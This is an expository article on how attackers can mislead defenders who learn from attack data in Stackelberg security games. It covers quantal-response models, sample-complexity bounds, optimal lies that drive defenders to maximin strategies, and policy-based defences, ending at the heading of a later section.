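# Poisoning the learned model of the attacker in security games

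## Security games and how defenders came to learn from past attacks

A security game is a mathematical model of a contest between a defender, who has too few guards or patrols to protect everything, and an attacker, who looks for a weak spot. Researchers in game theory and artificial intelligence use the model to schedule checkpoints at airports, boat patrols in harbours and ranger patrols in wildlife parks. To place patrols well, a defender needs some idea of what the attacker will do, often obtained by fitting a statistical model to records of past attacks. An attacker who understands how the defender learns can choose attacks that make this model inaccurate, then take advantage of the patrols based on it. Research on this in security games dates from 2019 and consists almost entirely of theorems and simulations.

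### The game

The standard version is the Stackelberg security game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one firm moves before the others. Here the defender moves first. It has T targets to protect and K resources (guards, patrol boats, ranger teams), with K smaller than T, and each resource can protect one target at a time. A fixed assignment would leave the same targets open every day, so the defender randomises. Its plan is a list of coverages $x_1, \dots, x_T$, where $x_i$ is the probability that target i is protected. The coverages add up to at most K. The attacker watches the patrols long enough to learn these probabilities, then picks one target without knowing where the guards will be that day.

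Four payoffs describe each target. If the attacker strikes target i and finds no guard, it collects a reward $R^a_i$ and the defender suffers a penalty $P^d_i$. If a guard is there, the attacker suffers a penalty $P^a_i$ and the defender collects a reward $R^d_i$. Weighting these by the coverage gives the expected utility of an attack on target i for each side:

$$U^d_i(x_i) = x_i R^d_i + (1 - x_i) P^d_i$$

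$$U^a_i(x_i) = x_i P^a_i + (1 - x_i) R^a_i$$

The model assumes that each side's reward at a target exceeds its penalty there, so extra coverage of a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker there. One side's loss need not equal the other's gain. For example, poachers may prize an animal that the park values no more than any other. An attacker type is a full list of the attacker's rewards and penalties at every target, and much of the difficulty in later work arises because the defender does not know which type it faces.

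*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example in which one guard protects two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack succeeds at either target and loses nothing if it fails. The attacker gains 3 from a success at A, 1 from a success at B, and nothing from a failure. A defender who knows these payoffs should favour A, but too much coverage there sends the attacker to B. It should therefore cover A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4, so that the attacker expects 3/4 from either target. If the attacker strikes A, the defender's expected utility is −1/4.

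This pair of choices is the game's strong Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the defender makes the best commitment given that the attacker responds optimally and breaks ties in the defender's favour. The assumption about ties matters because the defender would lose 3/4 if the attacker chose B instead. The usual justification is that the defender can reduce coverage of A slightly, making A strictly the better target while barely lowering the defender's payoff. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves that, under a mild condition on patrol schedules, every such defender plan is also an equilibrium plan of the game in which both sides move at once, without the attacker observing the plan first. The result can fail when the attacker can hit several targets together.

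A defender who knows nothing about the attacker can fall back on the maximin strategy, the plan with the best guaranteed result against the worst possible attacker:

$$\bar{x} \in \arg\max_x \min_i U^d_i(x_i)$$

The formula uses only the defender's own payoffs. In the example, the maximin plan covers each target half the time and yields −1/2 whichever target is attacked. Knowing the attacker's payoffs halves the defender's expected loss, from 1/2 to 1/4, so the defender has reason to try to learn them.

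### Why defenders turned to attack data

Three deployed systems motivated much of this research, and Kinsey describes them in the 2023 survey *An Exploration of Decision Making Models in the Face of Untrusted Data*. ARMOR scheduled security at Los Angeles International Airport. PROTECT planned US Coast Guard patrols in ports, using a model of attackers who choose imperfectly. PAWS planned ranger patrols against poachers in parks in Uganda and Malaysia, and estimated the poachers' behaviour from historical data.

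Defenders may not know the attacker's payoffs or how the attacker will choose a target. Some algorithms try to learn the payoffs by having the defender commit to a series of carefully chosen coverages, observe which target the attacker prefers under each, and narrow down the payoffs that would explain those choices. Even when the payoffs are known, a person may not pick the target that a calculation would pick, and the equilibrium plan can then perform badly. In the two-target game with coverages of 3/4 and 1/4, an attacker who tosses a coin between A and B reduces the defender's expected payoff to −1/2, which erases the plan's entire advantage over the maximin plan.

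Quantal response is the behaviour model that security researchers borrowed from economics to deal with this. It gives the probability of an attack on target i as

$$q_i(x; \lambda) = \frac{e^{\lambda U^a_i(x_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda U^a_j(x_j)}}$$

More attractive targets draw more attacks, but every target draws some. The rationality parameter λ controls how sharply the attacker discriminates. At λ = 0 every target is equally likely, whatever it is worth. As λ goes to infinity the attacker always takes the best target, which brings back the perfectly rational attacker of the equilibrium. Suppose the defender in the example covers both targets half the time, so that A is worth 1.5 to the attacker and B is worth 0.5. With λ = 0.55 the model sends 63% of attacks to A, and with λ = 3 it sends 95%. (λ multiplies a utility, so its size means something only relative to the units in which the payoffs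 come.)

Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, tested the model on people. Paid volunteers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, played an attacker choosing among eight gates with three guards behind them. They saw the coverage, reward and penalty at each gate, and earned a cent per point. The researchers estimated λ = 0.55 from 80 players in 35 versions of the game; data from an earlier study gave 0.76. They then computed plans with both values and tested them on new players across seven sets of payoffs. On average, the quantal-response plans beat the maximin plan by a statistically significant margin in all seven sets, and the plan for a perfectly rational attacker in six. Players' willingness to attack poor targets explains a good deal of this. In one payoff set, two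 rival methods that also allowed for human error left a gate almost unguarded because it offered the attacker a reward of 1 against a penalty of 10, but about a tenth of the players attacked it.

The maximin plan had the narrowest spread of results and generally the best worst case. Modelling the attacker improves the average result but gives up some of the worst-case guarantee. That tradeoff seems sound when the attackers are volunteers with no stake in what the experimenter learns from them.

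Quantal response soon acquired a variant. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, replaced the expected utility in the exponent with a weighted sum of what the attacker sees:

$$\hat{U}^a_i = w_1 x_i + w_2 R^a_i + w_3 P^a_i$$

The result is subjective utility quantal response, or SUQR. It adds a probability to a payoff, which is odd in decision theory, but it fits people's choices better. Fitting it to 33 players in ten games gave weights of −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty. With these weights, adding ten percentage points of coverage deters an attacker as much as removing 2.7 points of reward. SUQR's predictions were statistically compatible with the players' choices in 51% of 100 further payoff structures, compared with 8% for plain quantal response.

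The same study also tested whether defenders should model the attacker at all. It compared SUQR with MATCH, a method that uses no behaviour model and instead limits how much the defender loses when the attacker strays from its best target. MATCH had earlier outperformed quantal response, but across 22 payoff structures SUQR plans were significantly better in 13 and MATCH plans in one. The comparison matters here because, as Gan and colleagues point out, methods that gather no information from the attacker are immune to manipulation, though they produce weaker plans.

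### The learning phase and the planning phase

Once the defender has a behaviour model, it works in two steps. In *Partial Adversarial Behavior Deception in Security Games*, Nguyen, Sinha and He (2021) describe these steps in the form that most of the later literature uses. In their version, the defender knows the attackers' payoffs and needs to learn only λ.

In the learning phase the defender has played M different plans, and for each plan $x^m$ it has counted the attacks $z^m_i$ on each target. It then chooses the λ that makes this record most probable, a procedure known as maximum likelihood estimation:

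$$\lambda^* \in \arg\max_\lambda \sum_m \sum_i z^m_i \log q_i(x^m; \lambda)$$

This computation is easy because, as Yang and colleagues show, the function is concave in λ, so any peak that a search finds is the highest one. Setting the function's slope to zero shows that, at the best-fitting λ, the model's predicted average utility for attackers equals the average utility of the targets they actually chose. Once the plans and payoffs are fixed, the record affects the estimate only through this second average, so repeated attacks on poor targets lower the estimate.

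In the two-target game, with each target covered half the time, A is worth exactly one point more to the attacker than B, so the fitted λ is the logarithm of the ratio of attacks on A to attacks on B. A record of 68 attacks on A and 32 on B gives a λ of about 0.75, and a record of 95 and 5 gives about 2.9. If every attack falls on A, the estimate is infinite.

In the planning phase the defender treats the fitted λ* as the truth and computes the coverages that serve it best against such an attacker:

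$$x^* \in \arg\max_x \sum_i q_i(x; \lambda^*)\, U^d_i(x_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i \le K,\; 0 \le x_i \le 1$$

This problem is harder because the objective can have several peaks. Yang and colleagues ran a local search from 300 random starting points; later algorithms find the optimum by a binary search over the defender's achievable utility. A defender who believes its attackers are erratic (a low λ) spreads its coverage more evenly. In the two-target game, the coverages are about 0.63 and 0.37 when λ is 0.75, and about 0.71 and 0.29, close to the equilibrium, when λ is 20.

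A single λ usually has to stand for everybody. Park rangers who find a snare mostly cannot tell which poacher set it, so the defender pools all attacks and fits one model to the whole population. The pipeline as a whole is an instance of two-stage learning, in which the model aims at predictive accuracy and the plan comes afterwards. (Decision-focused learning, which trains the model directly for the quality of the resulting decisions, came into this literature later.)

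### How much data, and data about what

Sinha, Kar and Tambe (2015), in *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, worked out how many recorded attacks such a defender needs. They used the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) framework, a standard tool of learning theory. It asks how large a sample must be so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned model's expected error lies within α of the best that any model of its class could achieve. For a generalised form of SUQR, with a separate constant for each target, a sufficient sample size grows as

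$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{\alpha^2}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + T \log\frac{T}{\alpha}\right)\right)$$

They also analysed a far more flexible model, which requires only that the attacker's response change smoothly with coverage. For this model, the term in T becomes $T^{T+1}/\alpha^T$. Going from 10 targets to 20 multiplies $T^{T+1}$ by about 2 × 10<sup>16</sup>, compared with about 2.6 for T log T.

These are upper bounds, and the models needed less data in practice. The researchers tested them on poaching records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, with 655 attacks in 2012 spread over 2,423 cells of one square kilometre. The flexible model had the lowest error in predicting the number of attacks per cell (2.15 on a logarithmic scale, against 2.47 for generalised SUQR and 2.9 for the standard form), although the bound for so many targets would require an impractically large amount of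 data. Error fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. In the simpler task of predicting whether a cell would see any attack, error fell from 2.81 with a quarter of the data to 1.8 with all of it, and the researchers estimated that two more years of records would lower it only to 1.64. The data also had flaws that no formula could correct, because rangers miss much of the poaching and the researchers had to estimate the patrol probabilities from patrol logs.

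*Beware the Soothsayer*, by Ford, Nguyen and colleagues, showed that a defender can predict attacks well and still plan badly. It compared the accuracy of attacker models with the success of the plans computed from them in experiments with human players. In ordinary security games, more accurate models led to more successful plans. In network security games, where the attacker picks a route through a graph and the defender guards its edges, a model's accuracy was a poor guide to how well its plan would do. Accuracy was a better guide when the attackers in the training set had more options, even with the same number of attacks.

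The PAC analysis gives a reason, which is that accuracy is averaged over the plans the defender has already played. Sinha and colleagues prove that a plan computed from the learned model comes close to the best possible one, but the proof requires the record to contain defender plans near both the true optimum and the plan the model recommends. They describe an extreme case in which the defender has only ever played one poor plan. A model can then forecast attacks against that plan perfectly but be worthless for every other plan, including those the defender would like to switch to. They advise collecting attacks against many different plans rather than many attacks against a few. The number of plans needed depends on the model. *Learning and Planning in the Feature Deception Problem* (2019) cites a result that three are enough for an SUQR model.

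All of this assumes that attackers behave the same way before and after the defender learns from them. In the PAC analysis, the recorded attacks are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and the guarantee covers only future attacks from that distribution. It does not cover an attacker who behaves deceptively during the learning phase and then changes behavior. More data does not help, because it only makes the defender's model of the deceptive behavior more accurate.

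### Poisoning the record

Data poisoning means shaping or corrupting training data so that the model learned from it benefits the attacker. The term comes from machine learning, where researchers usually measure the damage in lost accuracy. In a security game, reducing the model's accuracy is only a means to a higher payoff for the attacker. Nguyen and colleagues classify the deception they study as a "causative attack", which works by influencing what a system learns. They stress that both sides care about the utilities they receive after the defender acts on the model.

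The two-target game shows how much an attacker can gain or lose by poisoning the defender's data. Suppose one perfectly rational attacker produces all the recorded attacks while the defender covers each target with probability 1/2. If the attacker honestly attacks A every time, the defender infers a perfectly rational opponent, covers A with probability 3/4 and B with 1/4, and holds the attacker to 0.75 per attack. If the attacker instead sends 32 of its first 100 attacks to B, the defender fits λ = 0.75 and covers A with probability 0.63 and B with 0.37. The attacker then goes back to A and collects about 1.12 per attack, while the defender's expected utility drops from −0.25 to −0.37. The attacker gave up one point on each of the 32 misleading attacks, so it comes out ahead only if the defender sticks with the plan for nearly 90 attacks in the planning phase.

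In that example the attacker poisons the record by carrying out real attacks chosen to mislead. It needs no access to the defender's computers, and the record is accurate, since every attack took place where the defender logged it. Because the attacker works only through real attacks, it can add its own to the record but cannot remove anyone else's, and it passes up better targets while it is misleading the defender.

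An attacker facing a defender who probes with trial plans can instead respond to each plan as an attacker with different payoffs would, so that the defender's algorithm infers a false attacker type. Gan and colleagues study this form of deception. They ignore the attacker's losses during learning, on the grounds that learning is quick and the resulting plan stays in force for many rounds. They also assume that the attacker keeps up the pretence afterwards to avoid giving itself away.

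An intruder could also alter the stored records, by changing the logged location of an attack or the features a model uses to predict. The intruder would have to breach the defender's systems or data supply, but would avoid the losses from making poor attacks and could also change records of other people's behaviour. Kinsey treats stored data as a point of attack for any system that turns predictions into decisions, and found almost no research on it as of 2023. Research on security games has mainly covered misleading attacks and false answers to probes.

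## 2019: attackers who pretend to have different payoffs

Since 2009, computer scientists have published algorithms that find the defender's best plan by trying out coverages and watching how the attacker responds. Their guarantees hold only if the attacker always picks the target that is truly best for it. Three papers in 2019 dropped that condition and examined what an attacker could achieve by lying.

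In the two-target game of the previous section, a successful attack is worth 3 to the attacker at A and 1 at B. Suppose the defender starts with the guard mostly at B and shifts coverage towards A. An honest attacker strikes A until coverage of A passes 3/4, then switches to B. The defender learns the equilibrium plan, (3/4, 1/4), from this switching point.

Gan and colleagues then let the attacker respond as though a success at A were worth only 1, so it switches to B when the coverage of A passes 1/2. The defender concludes that the attacker values the targets equally and chooses the coverage (1/2, 1/2). An attacker with those values would be indifferent between the targets, so this one can attack A without revealing its lie. Its true reward there is still 3, so it expects 3/2, twice the 3/4 it would get by answering honestly. The defender's expected utility falls from −1/4 to −1/2.

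That figure is also what the defender would get from its maximin strategy, which it could have computed without running a single trial.

### Why the best lie leads to the maximin strategy

To study lies in general, Gan and colleagues compress the learning process into one step. The attacker reports a type, and the defender computes its best plan against that type. An attacker of true type θ then looks for the fake type β that solves

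$$\max_{\beta,\,x,\,t}\; U^{\theta}_t(x_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad (x,t) \in \arg\max_{x',\; i \in BR_\beta(x')} U^d_i(x'_i)$$

where $U^\theta_t$ is the attacker's true expected utility at target t, and $BR_\beta(x')$ is the set of targets that an attacker of type β would find best under the plan x′. The constraint requires x and t to form a strong Stackelberg equilibrium of the game that the defender believes it is playing. The objective counts what the attacker really gets. The fake type can be anything, as long as its reward exceeds its penalty at each target.

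For every true type, there is an optimal lie that leads the defender to play a maximin strategy, even though the attacker can choose from infinitely many types to imitate.

The proof rests on a limit to what any lie can achieve. Let $\bar{u}$ be the payoff that the maximin strategy guarantees. Whatever type the defender believes in, the plan it computes must promise it at least $\bar{u}$, because otherwise it would play the maximin strategy instead. The attacker therefore cannot arrange to strike a target where the defender expects less than $\bar{u}$, and this sets a minimum coverage for whichever target t it means to strike:

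$$x_t \ge \max\left\{0,\; \frac{\bar{u} - P^d_t}{R^d_t - P^d_t}\right\}$$

Setting the coverage of every target to its minimum at once gives a maximin strategy. An attacker who faces this strategy can attack the target it truly likes best, which is guarded as lightly as any lie could make it, so no other lie can do better. In the two-target game the minimum is 1/2 at both targets, so the attacker can earn at most 3/2 by lying.

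The attacker still needs a fake type that makes the defender choose this plan. The obvious candidate is the zero-sum type, whose gains are exactly the defender's losses. The maximin strategy is the best plan against this type and usually leaves it indifferent between all targets, so the attacker can strike whichever target it actually prefers. Pretending that A is worth 1 was such a lie, because it made the attacker's rewards match the defender's losses.

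A complication arises when a target matters so little to the defender that the maximin strategy leaves it unguarded. A zero-sum attacker would not bother with that target, so a liar who wants it must claim to value it somewhat more. Nguyen and Xu (2019), in *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games*, prove the same theorem by a different route and give an example with one guard and three targets:

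| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender's reward / penalty | 1 / −3 | 3 / −2 | 1 / 0 |
| Attacker's true reward / penalty | 2 / −3 | 1 / −1 | 1 / −1 |
| Attacker's feigned reward / penalty | 3 / −1 | 2 / −3 | 1/3 / −2/3 |
| Coverage against an honest attacker | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Coverage after the lie | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

In both cases the attacker strikes target 3. The lie leaves that target unguarded, which raises the attacker's payoff from 1/3 to 1 and lowers the defender's from 1/3 to 0. The defender still does better than its guarantee of −1/3, because the attacker happens to prefer a target whose loss does the defender relatively little harm.

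Nguyen and Xu show that no lie can lure the guard away from target 1, where an unopposed attack would bring the attacker 2. They work out exactly which combinations of defender plan and attacked target a lie can produce. The defender must do at least as well at the attacked target as at every other target it guards, since otherwise it would move some coverage from that other target to the attacked one. It must also have no spare guards that could still be useful. The defender would never settle on a plan that left target 1 open, because an attack there would lose it 3, far more than it stands to lose at the targets it would be guarding.

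Gan and colleagues strengthen the theorem for games in which the maximin strategy leaves every target partly guarded. They consider this the normal case because few defenders would protect a worthless target or have guards to spare. In these games, every optimal lie leads to the maximin strategy, however the defender chooses among equally good plans, and claiming to be the zero-sum type is always an optimal lie. The defender then receives exactly $\bar{u}$ and gains nothing from learning.

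When the attacker lies, the defender loses what it hoped to gain from learning but ends up no worse off than if it had never tried to learn. This limit on the harm depends on assumptions that may not hold in practice.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The most important assumption is that the attacker keeps up the pretence after the defender has chosen a strategy. The attacker loses nothing by doing so if it has told the optimal lie, because the target it attacks is then also the one it truly prefers under the maximin strategy. But an attacker who plans to drop the pretence can tell a different lie. In the two-target game, it could pretend that A is worth 0.01. The defender would then cover B with probability 0.99, and the attacker could attack A for an expected payoff of about 2.97. The defender's expected utility would be about −0.99, which is nearly the worst possible outcome and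 well below the maximin guarantee.

The risk of exposure may deter an attacker who expects to face the same defender for many rounds. It is less likely to deter one who needs only one success, and a defender facing such an attacker should not rely on the protection that the maximin payoff seems to offer.

The analysis also ignores what the attacker loses by lying while the defender is still learning. In the two-target game, the liar answers falsely whenever a trial plan covers A with a probability between 1/2 and 3/4. If the trial plans use the guard fully, it loses less than one point with each false answer. After the learning phase, it gains an extra 0.75 points per round from the lie, so it recovers the loss from even twenty false answers within 27 rounds. Ignoring this loss is harder to justify when the attacker makes only a few attacks between patrol revisions.

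The lie also has to be one the defender would believe. The stronger theorem requires only that the defender consider the zero-sum type possible. Gan and colleagues find this assumption natural because the two sides are adversaries, but it is doubtful in some settings. Park managers who know the black-market price of ivory, for example, may not believe that a poacher's gains exactly equal the park's losses.

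Nguyen and Xu studied attackers who can lie only within limits. In one version, the attacker must report each reward and penalty within a given interval. In another, it can lie about only a limited number of targets. If the zero-sum type falls within the intervals, pretending to be that type is still optimal. Otherwise, the attacker has to compute its best lie. For each target, it assumes it will strike there and searches the permitted payoffs for those that draw the most coverage away from that target. It then compares the results using its true payoffs. The computing time grows exponentially with the number of targets, but Nguyen and Xu solved games with 160 targets in about 455 seconds.

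They tested this on randomly generated games with rewards between 1 and 10, in which the two sides' payoffs ranged from uncorrelated to strongly opposed. Each average covered 250 games. The intervals had a size of 1 or 2, so the attacker could misstate its payoffs only slightly. Lying still raised the attacker's average utility and lowered the defender's, by amounts the researchers call significant. Wider intervals made the effect larger. So did letting the attacker lie about a larger share of the targets, with diminishing returns. A defender who can rule out the zero-sum type is therefore better off, but an attacker can still gain from small lies about its payoffs.

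### Committing to a policy

The lies work because the attacker knows how the defender will react to each one. Gan and colleagues propose that the defender decide in advance how to react to every attacker type it might learn, instead of playing the learned plan unchanged.

Suppose the defender in the two-target game learns that the attacker values both targets equally. It covers A with probability 1/2 as before, but now covers B with probability 49/100. An attacker who truly valued them equally would strictly prefer B. The lying attacker must also attack B to keep up the pretense, but its true reward there is only 1, so its expected reward is 0.51. It would have expected 0.75 by being honest, so it no longer has a reason to tell this lie.

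The defender has to tailor the adjustment to the report. If it subtracted 0.01 from B's coverage regardless of the report, an honest attacker would face coverages of 0.75 at A and 0.24 at B and would prefer B, so the defender's payoff would be −0.76 instead of −0.25. A lying attacker could do even better by claiming a reward of 99 at A. The defender would then cover A with probability 0.99 and leave B uncovered, and the attacker would attack B for a guaranteed reward of 1.

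The adjustment also works only if the attacker keeps acting as though its pretended payoffs were real, which is the same assumption that limited the harm of lying. An attacker that claimed equal values and then struck A anyway would still have an expected payoff of 3/2. The attack would reveal the lie, but the model has no later rounds in which the defender could respond.

In the general form, the defender commits to a policy, a rule that assigns a plan and a target for the attacker to strike to each type the attacker might report. The target must be a best choice for the reported type under that plan. If several targets tie, the defender can steer the attacker towards one of them with a tiny change in coverage. The attacker learns the policy from the defender's announcement or from long experience, then reports the type whose assigned outcome it likes best. This is again a Stackelberg game,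 but the defender now commits to a policy instead of a single plan.

Judging a policy by its worst result would be useless. No policy can earn more than the maximin payoff against an attacker who really is of the zero-sum type, and a defender who believes every report already gets that much. Gan and colleagues therefore compare the defender's result against each type with what it would have got had that type been honest. They call the lowest of these ratios the efficiency of the policy:

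$$\text{EoP}(\pi) = \min_{\theta} \frac{\text{defender's utility against type } \theta \text{ under policy } \pi}{\text{defender's utility against an honest type } \theta}$$

They first shift all payoffs so that none is negative, because the ratio would not make sense otherwise. In the two-target game, adding 1 changes the defender's result against an honest attacker from −1/4 to 3/4, and its result after the lie becomes 1/2. If the only possible types are the true one and the one with equal values, a defender who believes every report has an efficiency of 2/3. Reducing B's coverage to 49/100 after a report of equal values, and otherwise playing the learned plan, raises this to 0.98. The remaining 0.02 is the efficiency lost to this adjustment when the attacker does value the targets equally. However, the measure depends on the size of the shift. Adding 2 instead of 1 would raise the efficiency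 of the defender who believes every report from 2/3 to 6/7 without changing anything in the game, so a figure close to 1 does not always mean that lying does little damage.

When the possible types form a finite list, the defender can find the most efficient policy quickly. It picks an efficiency ξ to aim for, checks whether any policy achieves it, and narrows down the highest achievable value by binary search. The check takes the types one at a time, starting with the one that would be best for the defender if honest. For each type it finds the lowest coverage of every target at which

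- an attack there would still leave the defender with at least the fraction ξ of its honest payoff against this type, and
- no type already dealt with would prefer this outcome to its own.

The policy then assigns the type its favourite target under these coverages. It also lowers any coverage that is higher than in the type's honest equilibrium plan, so that there are always enough guards.

The order matters because a lie does harm only when an attacker against whom the defender would do well pretends to be one against whom it would do badly. If a type further down the list instead pretends to be one higher up, the defender gets at least ξ of its payoff against the higher type, which is larger than its payoff against the true type. Gan and colleagues prove that this procedure finds a policy with efficiency ξ whenever one exists, in time polynomial in the numbers of guards, targets and types.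 Under this policy, every type does best by reporting honestly. With 5,000 types and 500 targets, the computation took 480.54 seconds on an ordinary computer of the time, not counting the time existing algorithms need to compute the equilibrium plans.

A real defender may be unable to list the possible types, so the researchers offer a shortcut that applies the quantal response formula to the defender instead of the attacker. After a report, the defender computes the usual equilibrium plan. It then steers the attacker to a random target among those the reported type would find equally good, instead of always choosing the one best for the defender. The probability of target i is proportional to $e^{\varphi U^d_i}$, so the defender favors targets where an attack hurts it less, and a larger φ strengthens this preference. The random choice matters only to an attacker that lied in order to strike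 a particular target, since an honest one finds all these targets equally good.

The shortcut is not guaranteed to work, and it fails in the two-target game. After the lie, both targets are equally good for the defender too, so the attacker ends up at A half the time and at B the other half. Its average payoff is 1, which is less than 3/2 but still more than the 3/4 it would get by being honest. Changing the reward at A does not help, because for any reward r, lying gives the attacker (r + 1)/4, which is never less than the r/(r + 1) it gets from honesty. The shortcut works better when the reported type would value targets that the real attacker hardly wants. Suppose one guard protects three targets of equal value to the defender, and the attacker values two of them at 10 and the third at 0.1. The attacker then gets 5 by being honest but only about 4.47 by claiming equal values, because a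 third of its attacks must go to the nearly worthless target.

In simulations, the harm done by lying depended mostly on whether the list of possible attacker types included the zero-sum type. Gan and colleagues drew 100 random attacker types for games with 50 targets and 10 guards, varied how closely the types resembled the zero-sum type, and averaged the results over at least 50 runs. A defender who believed every report lost very little, and the optimal policy did only slightly better. When the researchers added the zero-sum type itself to each list, believing every report did much worse than the optimal policy, which sometimes recovered nearly everything the defender would have got from honest attackers. The quantal-response policies mostly fell in between, and took only 0.20 seconds to compute for 5,000 types and 500 targets.

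Losses were small in the first set of games, but Nguyen and Xu found significant ones for attackers who could not reach the zero-sum type. The difference probably arises because the attackers had different lies to choose from. A list of 100 random types may contain nothing very useful to a given attacker, whereas an attacker who can adjust each payoff within an interval can fit the lie to the game. The shifted payoffs in the efficiency measure may also make losses look smaller. Neither set of experiments used human players or records of real attacks.

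### Beyond security games

The maximin result depends on the structure of security games, in which more coverage of a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker at that target. In other Stackelberg games, whose players are usually called the leader and the follower, the two sides' interests may partly coincide. Nguyen and Xu illustrate this with the battle of the sexes, a textbook game in which two people want to go out together but disagree about where. The leader gets 2 and the follower 1 if both go to the opera, the payoffs are reversed if both go to the basketball, and neither gets anything if they go to different places. If the follower is honest, the leader commits to the opera. If the follower pretends that the game is zero-sum, the leader plays its maximin strategy and the follower gets 4/3 on average. The follower does better by pretending to prefer basketball whatever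 the leader does, because the leader then goes to the basketball too and the follower gets 2.

Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) show in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* that a follower free to claim any payoffs can bring about a combination of leader strategy and follower response if and only if it gives the leader at least its maximin payoff. In the battle of the sexes, the leader's maximin payoff is 2/3 and it gets 1 when both players go to the basketball, so the follower can bring about its preferred outcome.

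One half of the theorem is immediate, because a leader offered less than its maximin payoff would play its maximin strategy instead. For the other half, suppose the follower wants the leader to choose a particular strategy. The follower could pretend that it would answer every other strategy with whatever response is worst for the leader. No other strategy would then give the leader more than its maximin payoff, so the leader would accept the one the follower wants. But the leader may notice the pretence, because a follower with genuine payoffs divides the leader's possible strategies into convex regions, one for each response, and the pretended responses may not fit that pattern. Birmpas and colleagues prove that the follower can always find fake payoffs that produce the same outcome, so that its responses are exactly those of some possible honest follower.

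The follower can find its best lie efficiently. For each of its own responses j it solves one linear program,

$$\max_x\; u^F(x, j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad u^L(x, j) \ge M$$

where $u^F$ and $u^L$ are the true utilities of follower and leader and M is the leader's maximin payoff. It then picks the response with the highest value. Applied to a security game, the condition $u^L \ge M$ becomes the minimum coverage of the attacked target, which brings back the earlier theorem. The two security papers add that the attacker can manage with fake payoffs that respect the form of a security game, with one reward and one penalty per target.

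The follower's relative gain from lying has no upper limit. In an example where each side has two strategies, an honest follower gets α and the leader gets 1 − α, for some α between 0 and 1. By lying, the follower can raise its payoff to 1 and reduce the leader's to 0. With α = 0.1, the follower's payoff rises tenfold and the leader loses its entire 0.9.

The lie in this example is also risky for the follower. A leader who believes it expects 0 from every strategy, so it might choose one that doesn't benefit the follower. A lie that leaves the leader with a single best strategy would be safer. Birmpas and colleagues show that such a lie nearly always exists. Unless the leader has two or more equally good strategies against some fixed response of the follower, there is a lie that leads to a unique equilibrium and gives the follower a payoff arbitrarily close to the best achievable one.

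A leader can defend itself with a policy here too, an idea that first appeared in this general setting. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the leader knows the possible follower types and the probability of each. In its main example, a ranger can patrol one of two areas, and changing black-market prices produce two equally likely types of poacher. A type-A poacher gains 3 from success in area 1 and 1/3 from success in area 2. A type-B poacher gains 1 from success in either area. Both types lose 1 if caught. The ranger gains 1 for a catch in area 1 and 0.99 for a catch in area 2, and loses 1 if the poacher succeeds.

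Against honest poachers, the ranger would patrol the two areas with probabilities (3/4, 1/4) for type A and (1/2, 1/2) for type B. The ranger's expected payoff would be 1/2 against type A and 0 against type B, or 1/4 on average. But a type-A poacher can raise its own payoff from 0 to 1 by posing as type B, and the ranger then expects 0 from both. The ranger can prevent this by keeping the same two plans and steering anyone who claims to be type B into area 2. This lowers the ranger's payoff by 0.005 against a genuine type-B poacher, who has no preference between the areas. A type-A poacher would expect to lose 1/3 in area 2, so it does better by being honest. The ranger then averages 0.2475, nearly as much as if lying were impossible. Using a single plan against everyone would also avoid the problem, but the ranger would average 0.

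This kind of steering depends on tiny differences in coverage, and a real patrol schedule may not be that precise. Gan, Xu and colleagues tested how much precision is necessary by requiring that the follower prefer the intended action, and the intended report, by at least a set margin. With payoffs between −1 and 1, the leader lost nothing noticeable at a margin of 0.001 and 2 or 3 per cent at 0.01. At 0.1 it lost between 21 and 39 per cent, depending on the kind of policy and the size of the game.

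Finding the best policy is much harder in general games than in security games. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm can guarantee substantially more than 1/n of the best policy's value when there are n follower types. Finding the best policy for each type separately and keeping the most valuable one already guarantees 1/n. The efficiency measure that Gan and colleagues use for security games leads to an NP-complete problem in general games.

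The leader can avoid this difficulty by randomizing more and requiring that every type do best by telling the truth. In what Gan, Xu and colleagues call a mixed policy, the leader responds to a report by drawing at random from several combinations of strategy and induced response. A linear program finds the best truthful mixed policy in polynomial time. In an example with three poacher types, the extra randomness raises the defender's expected utility from at most 1/3 to 2/3, because a liar can no longer count on being sent to the area it wants.

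In their simulations of random games, a leader who believed every report usually did almost as well as one who faced only honest followers, which is better than the theory would suggest. Lying hurt the leader more when there were more follower types and less when there were more actions. When the games mixed two groups of types whose interests conflicted with the leader's to different degrees, a credulous leader did clearly worse than one using the best policies.

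The results are mild partly because a follower's lie sometimes helps the leader. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma where one player commits first, an honest follower would always defect, so the leader defects too and both lose 2. If the follower pretends to prefer cooperation, the leader commits to cooperating, the follower cooperates too, to maintain the pretense, and both lose only 1. Random games contain many such opportunities. Security games have fewer, because the two sides always disagree about whether an attack should succeed, and Gan, Xu and colleagues expect deception to be more common and more harmful there.

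These defences all assume that the defender can list the types or compute a plan for whichever type it learns. Birmpas and colleagues describe finding the best policy as very challenging when followers may claim any payoffs, and they leave the problem open. They also leave open how much a leader can lose, and whether a follower can still compute its best lie when it must stay close to the truth.

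*Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) examines the reverse case, in which the leader deceives a follower who learns. The follower chooses actions with a bandit algorithm, which favours actions that have given high payoffs so far or have rarely been tried. The leader first plays so that one action gives the follower high payoffs, which raises the follower's average for that action. The leader then changes its play to exploit the follower's continued preference for it. In games whose payoffs meet certain conditions, the leader provably gets a higher total payoff than it would from the strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

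## 2020 to 2022: attackers who supply all the data and feign poor judgement

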